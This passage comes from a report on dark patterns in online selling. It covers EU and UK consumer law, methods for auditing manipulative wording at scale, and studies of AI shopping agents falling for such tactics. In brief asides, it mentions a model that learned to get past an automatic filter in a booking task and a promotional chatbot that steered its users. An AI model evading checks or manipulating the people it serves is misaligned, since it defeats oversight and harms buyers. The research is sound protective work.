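Businesses object to the cost and to the duplication. The Commission puts the cost to companies at €678 million a year, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *Digitale Fairness* ("Digital fairness"). It also estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second includes the value of people's time and may include money that would otherwise go to sellers, which would be a transfer and not a saving for the economy.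 Still, the benefit would have to be overstated about twentyfold before the costs exceeded it. The timetable may be a more serious complaint, because companies would have only 12 months after the law enters into force to redesign their sites.

BVDW (2025), a German association of digital businesses, argued before the proposal appeared that existing law already regulates dark patterns in principle, and that companies mainly need clearer definitions. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that existing law often prohibits them, but argues that they have spread anyway because regulators have to build a complicated case each time. Both positions support a precise blacklist, but they differ on the general ban in Article 10.

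### British law

In April 2025 the consumer protection part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the regulations through which Britain had applied the UCPD. The Act keeps the bans on misleading and aggressive practices and has its own blacklist, to which Parliament added fake reviews. The price a seller shows when first inviting a customer to buy must include every compulsory charge the seller can calculate. The StubHub pages described earlier, which showed fees late in the purchase, would fail this requirement.

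The larger change is in enforcement. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) previously had to take a company to court. It can now decide for itself that a company has broken the law, order compensation and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The CMA opened its first cases under these powers in November 2025, against eight companies including StubHub and AA Driving School. The cases concerned compulsory fees shown late, sales that may not have ended when the seller said, and extras added automatically. AA Driving School agreed in 2026 to pay a £4.2 million fine and refund learner drivers about £760,000, because its initial prices left out a £3 booking fee. The fine was more than five times the refund, which matters because a company that only has to return the money it took has little to lose by breaking the rules.

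One settled case is weak evidence of how the CMA will treat wording, because the authority has started with breaches that are easy to prove, such as leaving a compulsory fee out of the first price. A 2024 case under the previous law is more relevant. After a CMA investigation, the discount site Wowcher promised to change its countdown timers and claims such as "Running out!" It also agreed to give customers more than £4 million in credit over a membership that many had joined through a pre-ticked box.

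The Act has separate rules for subscriptions, including reminders, easy cancellation and a cooling-off period when a trial becomes a paid plan. These rules did not start with the rest of the Act, because the government postponed them from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest. They may therefore not apply to a particular British subscription, but the bans on misleading and aggressive practices still do.

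### A false low-stock message

Suppose a shop has 400 pairs of headphones in its warehouse but tells every visitor that only two are left. The shop's software, not its staff, wrote that message. It generated 30 messages and kept the one that sold the most headphones.

A false claim about availability, made to hurry buyers, is the easiest case. Buyers care about availability, so the claim is misleading under the UCPD and British law, and it may also match the blacklist entry on false time pressure. The use of software is no defence. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) confirms that the proposal would ban outright any false claim that a product is almost sold out. The AI Act is unlikely to apply, since the harm to each buyer is small.

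Partly true claims of scarcity are harder to judge. A booking site may have one room left in its own allocation while the hotel has twenty. In 2019, Booking.com promised European authorities that it would make clear when "last room available" referred only to its own site. A shop could do the same by writing "2 left at this price", if that is true.

### A true refusal label that causes guilt

A pet shop offers insurance at the checkout through two buttons of the same size and colour, labelled "Add cover for €9 a month" and "No, I'll leave my dog's vet bills to chance". The second label is accurate for an owner with no other insurance.

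The label is probably legal under current law. It doesn't mislead anyone about the price or the effect of clicking. To call it aggressive, an authority would have to show undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure that significantly limits the customer's ability to make an informed decision. A shop has little power over a customer who can refuse in one click. The label could be illegal if the shop repeated the question on four pages, or if the customer already had insurance, which would make the label false.

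Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act might apply to the guilt-inducing label, because a design can manipulate without deceiving. Much would depend on how courts define manipulation, and philosophers disagree about the definition too. It would help to test the label against a plain "No thanks". If 8% of customers bought the insurance with the plain label and 12% with the guilt-inducing one, a regulator would have evidence that the wording affected behaviour. The shop could reply that the label had only reminded people of a real risk, so the regulator would also want to know whether the extra buyers kept the policy once they had thought about it.

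In February, EDRi (2026) asked for a blacklist that included both fake scarcity and emotionally manipulative framing. Published accounts of the ten practices confirm that fake scarcity is included but don't mention emotional framing. Leaving it out would be defensible, since "emotional framing" also describes many charity appeals and road-safety posters, and an outright ban would apply regardless of degree.

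### A message for someone inferred to be lonely

A dating app's software detects that a user opens the app late at night, writes long messages and rarely gets answers. It places the user in a group labelled "lonely" and generates this message: "Sunday evenings don't have to be this quiet. Members get three times as many replies. €30 a month." In this example, the claim about replies is true.

The UCPD lets an authority judge a message by its effect on a vulnerable group if the trader could reasonably foresee that effect. The article lists infirmity, age and credulity, but the Commission's guidance treats these as examples and includes vulnerability that depends on circumstances. A message can also be aggressive if the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the person's judgement. A company whose app labels a user "lonely" would struggle to deny that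 it knew. It could more plausibly argue that ordinary loneliness isn't serious enough to impair judgement, and that a dating service is a reasonable thing to offer a lonely person. That argument is weaker if the user has just lost a partner and said so in a message.

The proposal would add circumstances to the definition of vulnerability, which Sibony and colleagues welcome, but it would still require them to be grave enough to impair judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal regards online vulnerability as something that comes and goes with money trouble, exhaustion or loneliness, and companies can detect such states and adapt to them. On her view, the threshold is too high to cover a passing bad mood, which is when software is most useful to a manipulator. British law is worded more broadly because it lists people's circumstances alongside age, health and credulity, and does not separately require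 them to be grave.

Article 12 would probably not apply, because loneliness isn't a protected category of data, although an inference that the user was depressed could count as health data. Article 13 would matter only if the app charged lonely people more. The dropped ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities would have fitted this message best, but applying it would have meant distinguishing exploiting loneliness from offering a remedy for it.

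The AI Act could apply if the app went as far as using invented admirers to keep a bereaved user paying until their savings were gone. The deception and the significant harm would both be clear in that case, but neither is clear when a user pays €30 a month for a real service.

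## How to find and prevent manipulative wording at scale

Regulators can apply these laws only to practices they know about. One person spending an hour on each of 11,000 online shops would need more than five years of full-time work, so researchers and regulators have looked for faster methods.

### The 2019 crawl

*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) describes a mostly automated search for dark patterns on shopping websites. The researchers narrowed a list of popular websites to English-language shops. A crawler, a program that opens web pages automatically, then found 53,180 product pages on 11,286 of them. Like a customer, it chose a size and colour, added the product to the basket and moved towards the checkout, saving the text at every step. In a trial on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout 66 times.

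The crawl collected about 13 million pieces of text. The researchers replaced every number with a placeholder, so that "Only 2 left" and "Only 7 left" counted as the same message, and removed duplicates. Clustering software sorted the remaining 1.3 million pieces into 10,277 groups with similar words. One researcher picked out 1,768 groups for closer review, and the team examined the sites behind them to decide what counted as a dark pattern.

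"Dark Patterns at Scale" reports 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites. The most common were low-stock messages (632), countdown timers (393), notices about other shoppers' activity (313) and confirmshaming (169). The researchers had their crawler return every four hours for five days to check which changing messages were false. They identified 234 deceptive messages and designs on 183 sites. They also found 22 outside companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns, two of which openly advertised features for deceptive messages. A regulator that stops one such supplier could remove dark patterns from many shops at once.

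The crawl found only five cases of fees revealed late, probably because it often failed to reach the checkout. It made no purchases, so it couldn't record what happened when a trial ended or a customer tried to cancel. It also analysed only text, so it could miss a refusal button in pale grey. The 11.1% share of sites with a dark pattern is therefore a minimum.

### What regulators' sweeps add

In a sweep, several authorities check many companies in the same period. Between 29 January and 2 February 2024, 27 authorities examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions, according to the FTC. About 76% had at least one possible dark pattern and nearly 67% had several, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC and Consumer Protection Networks Review Use of Dark Patterns*. In a parallel sweep, officials from privacy authorities encountered at least one dark pattern on about 97% of sites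 and apps when they tried to protect their privacy or find privacy information. An earlier European Commission check found manipulative practices at 148 of 399 online shops, or 37%, as cited in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026).

The figures of 11%, 37% and 76% come from different methods and different kinds of sites, so the rise doesn't show that dark patterns became seven times as common. The officials could notice layout and colour as well as text, and subscription services have more opportunities than ordinary shops to hide a renewal. The 2024 figures also count possible dark patterns, which is a much lower standard than a breach of the law. To measure a trend, researchers would have to repeat one method on the same kinds of sites.

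### How well AI auditors do

AI agents that operate a browser could make repeated checks cheaper. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, tested a GPT-5 agent on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Californian law lets people ask these companies for a copy of their data. The agent had to find out how to make the request, work through any form without submitting it, and report which of eight dark patterns it found, with evidence. The researchers compared its reports with human judgements on 100 of the sites.

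When the agent had only definitions of the patterns, it correctly judged whether a pattern was present 70.8% of the time. When told to act as an auditor, it found more of the real patterns but raised so many false alarms that its accuracy fell to 63.6%. Adding worked examples and instructions to reason step by step raised accuracy to 86.7%. The table shows this version's results for five of the eight patterns.

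| Pattern | Real cases the agent found | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting visual elements | 100% | 84.0% |
| Unnecessary steps | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Conflicting information | 71.0% | 95.7% |
| A maze of privacy pages | 72.7% | 61.5% |
| Hidden information | 40.5% | 85.0% |
| All eight patterns | 74.4% | 88.0% |

The agent did best when all the evidence was on one page. It had more trouble when it had to compare several pages or open a collapsed section. Some cases were matters of judgement, such as whether asking for a passport is a sensible precaution or an excessive barrier. The human annotators also disagreed about many cases until they discussed them.

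These results may slightly overstate the agent's performance, because the researchers drew some of the worked examples from the same 100 sites. They also exclude sites where the agent didn't finish. It completed 81% of all audits, and the rest failed mainly because of software crashes, tests designed to block bots, and forms that revealed new questions as the agent filled them in. If dark patterns were equally common on the unfinished sites, the agent would have found about 60% of them. The true share could be lower, since a request form that an agent can't find may be hard for people to find too.

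The audits cost about $0.52 per site. At that price, checking all 11,286 shops in the 2019 crawl would cost less than $6,000, although a checkout might take longer to audit than a privacy form. Sun and colleagues recommend using agents to flag sites for people to review. This is sensible because an error in one report out of eight is acceptable for choosing which sites to review, but too many for deciding whom to fine. Data-request forms contain little sales copy, so the study is weaker evidence of how well an agent would judge persuasive wording.

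### When every visitor sees different text

If software writes a different message for each visitor, an auditor who visits once will see only one message. Personalisation also undermines the 2019 method, which relied on many shops using nearly the same phrases. Auditors would need to collect messages from many people and group them by what they claim, for example by whether they state the renewal price.

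Researchers can collect them by creating test accounts with different profiles. Suppose they suspect that an app shows "Only $5" mainly to people who seem short of money. They could create 20 accounts that search for loans and 20 that search for luxury holidays. If the app shows "Only $5" to 17 of the loan-searching accounts and only six of the others, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A difference between just one account of each kind would be weak evidence, because the app may be showing headlines at random in an A/B test. But test accounts lack years of purchases and messages, so they may never trigger wording that depends on a long history.

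Real users can fill that gap by donating data. Volunteers might install a browser extension that records the offers they see, or upload their emails from a shop. These records show what people with real histories receive. However, volunteers may not resemble other customers, and their records can contain private information about them and their contacts. Companies can also obstruct the work. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected political advertisements from volunteers, saying it was protecting users' privacy.

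Access to a company's experiment logs would reveal versions that no volunteer saw. Regulators can demand such records in an investigation, as the FTC did with Amazon's internal documents. The EU's Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society, but it doesn't give them this access to ordinary shops. For personalised text, the logs are useful only if the company stores the exact wording each person saw and the information about that person that the software used.

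### Controls inside a company

Unlike outsiders, a company can inspect its text before customers see it. It could combine five controls, with the first applied when the software writes a message and the last when a winning version is about to reach most customers.

**Companies could tie factual claims to records.** The model would leave a blank for the number in stock, the price or the end of a sale, and other software would fill it from the company's database. If no record supported the claim, the message wouldn't run. Tang and colleagues tested a weaker version of this, an instruction that made their Gemini sellers exaggerate less. A database check should be more reliable than an instruction, but it is still largely a proposal, and it can't catch a misleading selection of true facts.

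**Companies can limit what the optimiser may change.** The software might be allowed to change the tone and the order of the benefits, but not the price, renewal terms, refusal button or cancellation process. AdLlama's drift penalty was a looser limit of this kind, but Meta didn't check accuracy in its experiment.

**The objective used to optimise wording should include refunds and complaints.** Suppose a company sells a $40 online course and tests two sales pages, showing each to 50,000 people. The second page falsely implies that the course includes personal tutoring. Each refund also costs the company $10 in staff time and payment fees.

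| Result | Plain page | Reworded page |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Refunds within 60 days | 40 | 230 |
| Sales after refunds | 960 | 920 |
| Revenue after refunds | $38,400 | $36,800 |
| Cost of handling refunds | $400 | $2,300 |
| Revenue after all refund costs | $38,000 | $34,500 |

The reworded page sells 15% more but earns the company about 9% less after refunds and their costs. The company could also subtract an amount for each complaint, to account for unhappy customers who don't ask for a refund.

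Bing already weighs revenue against signs that users are leaving, so using more than one measure is practical. No one has yet tested whether counting refunds against the score makes AI-written sales text more honest. A company could also improve its score by making refunds harder to get, so the optimiser should have no control over the refund process, and the company should track how many refund requests it refuses.

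**The company could keep a neutral comparison group** by permanently showing a plain page to, say, 5% of visitors, then surveying buyers from both groups about what they thought they were buying. This would detect misunderstandings that never lead to a refund. Random comparison is the best-tested of the five methods, but it only measures a problem. Amazon tested clearer Prime wording, and its executives still went back to the less clear version.

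**People should review the winning texts.** A person can easily review 50 versions of an email, but not a million personalised messages. Reviewers could concentrate on the texts that reach the most people, those with unusual refund rates and a random sample of the rest. They should see the evidence behind each claim, since a false statement about stock looks the same as a true one. People reviewed the AI-written emails in Meta's 50-version experiment, but the published results don't show how many misleading ones they caught. An automatic filter can't fully replace reviewers because a model can learn to get past it, as one did in Williams and colleagues' booking task.

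Designers could also send an AI agent through a page before release to see whether it ends up with something it wasn't told to buy. Guo and colleagues suggest this because agents in their experiment fell for dark patterns about as often as people did. The researchers caution that agents don't have human emotions or get tired, so companies would still need to check the results with people.

### Can a shopping agent protect its user?

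An AI agent that shops for someone might resist manipulation better than its user, because it has no family to feel guilty about and can read all the small print. Three studies have tested this in different settings. Guo and colleagues added dark patterns to real websites. For *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) built four websites of their own. For *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) used AI to generate 600 tasks, each with a dark pattern that a careful user could avoid.

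| Study | How often agents fell for a dark pattern | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 32% to 38%, depending on the agent | 32.5% |
| Ersoy and colleagues | 12% to 72%, with an average of 41% | Not tested |
| Cuvin and colleagues | 60% to 79% | 31% |

In tests by Guo and colleagues, no agent was clearly better than people at avoiding dark patterns. Agents, much like people, resisted confirmshaming but missed hidden information and preselected extras. The human participants were young, well educated and used to shopping online, so an agent might still help someone less experienced.

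Cuvin and colleagues found that messages about a product's popularity swayed agents between 60% and 94% of the time, but people only 18%. In contrast, the agents tested by Guo and colleagues avoided fake social proof more than 90% of the time. The two studies' tasks may explain the difference. Many of the messages in Guo and colleagues' study promoted an extra that the user hadn't requested, which is easier to refuse than a hint about which air fryer is best.

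A low rate of falling for dark patterns can also mean that an agent is bad at completing tasks. The agent that fell for only 12% of the dark patterns on the sites built by Ersoy and colleagues avoided the pattern but failed the task in two thirds of its attempts, sometimes because it gave up before reaching the pattern. The agents that completed the most tasks were among the most vulnerable. Cuvin and colleagues also found that dark patterns worked on 38.5% of attempts by the smallest model in one family and 73.7% by the largest, but the smallest completed only about 12% of its tasks, so its lower rate may partly reflect its inability to complete them.

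### What newer agents get wrong

The most recent large test suggests that newer models resist manipulation better but still have serious weaknesses. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces and gave agents requests that each had exactly one best product. In the neutral version, agents from five model families bought that product 78.6% of the time. When the marketplace used sponsored listings, late fees, urgency messages and other commercial tactics, the figure fell to 17.3%. No message misstated a relevant fact, and the agent could find all the information it needed before buying.

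A purchase that wasn't the best could still be acceptable, so the drop doesn't mean that most users got something useless. The study also had no human shoppers for comparison. On the general shopping site, GPT-5.6 Sol with little time to reason bought the best product every time in the neutral version. Each on its own, sponsored placement cut this to 63.3%, biased search rankings to 75.0% and late fees to 83.3%. Scarcity messages, promotional wording and the other tactics lowered it by at most 10 percentage points each. An agent may therefore be a better defence against sales talk than against a shop that controls what appears first.

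More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score against all the tactics combined from 51.7% to 90.0%. Cuvin and colleagues found the opposite with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which became more vulnerable when it reasoned for longer. In one case it closed a pop-up promoting an air fryer, but later treated the pop-up as a clue that the product was good. Newer models may reason better about advertising. But GPT-5.6 Sol still failed in all 50 attempts when the shop had 2,112 products and used its steering tactics. Each time, it bought an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages of results.

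Personalised wording worked on some agents too. Shi and colleagues showed agents either a fixed pop-up offering 90% off or one that another language model had written to suit the shopper's goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clicked on the fixed pop-up 62% of the time and the personalised one every time. GPT-5.1 almost never clicked on either. But with only a general warning about untrustworthy websites, all five agents tested went ahead every time they reached a checkout with an unrequested item in the basket or a total that was 20% too high.

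Detailed safety rules reduced failures involving unrequested items to between 11% and 27%, but the agents still missed the inflated total at least 75% of the time. Checking the total takes only simple arithmetic, so ordinary software could do it more reliably than a prompted agent.

Li and colleagues got better results with a system that made the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool to check for missing evidence before paying. In the 2,112-product shop, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from zero to 80.0%, while similar advice in a prompt raised it only to 13.3%. The system took more than twice as long on the general shopping site, and a smaller open model gained little from it without extra training.

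Someone using a shopping agent can apply the same idea by stating a maximum total price, ruling out extras and subscriptions, and asking to approve the final basket. The user should also find out who pays for the agent, because an agent that earns commission could steer its user as the promotional chatbot did in the bookshop experiment.
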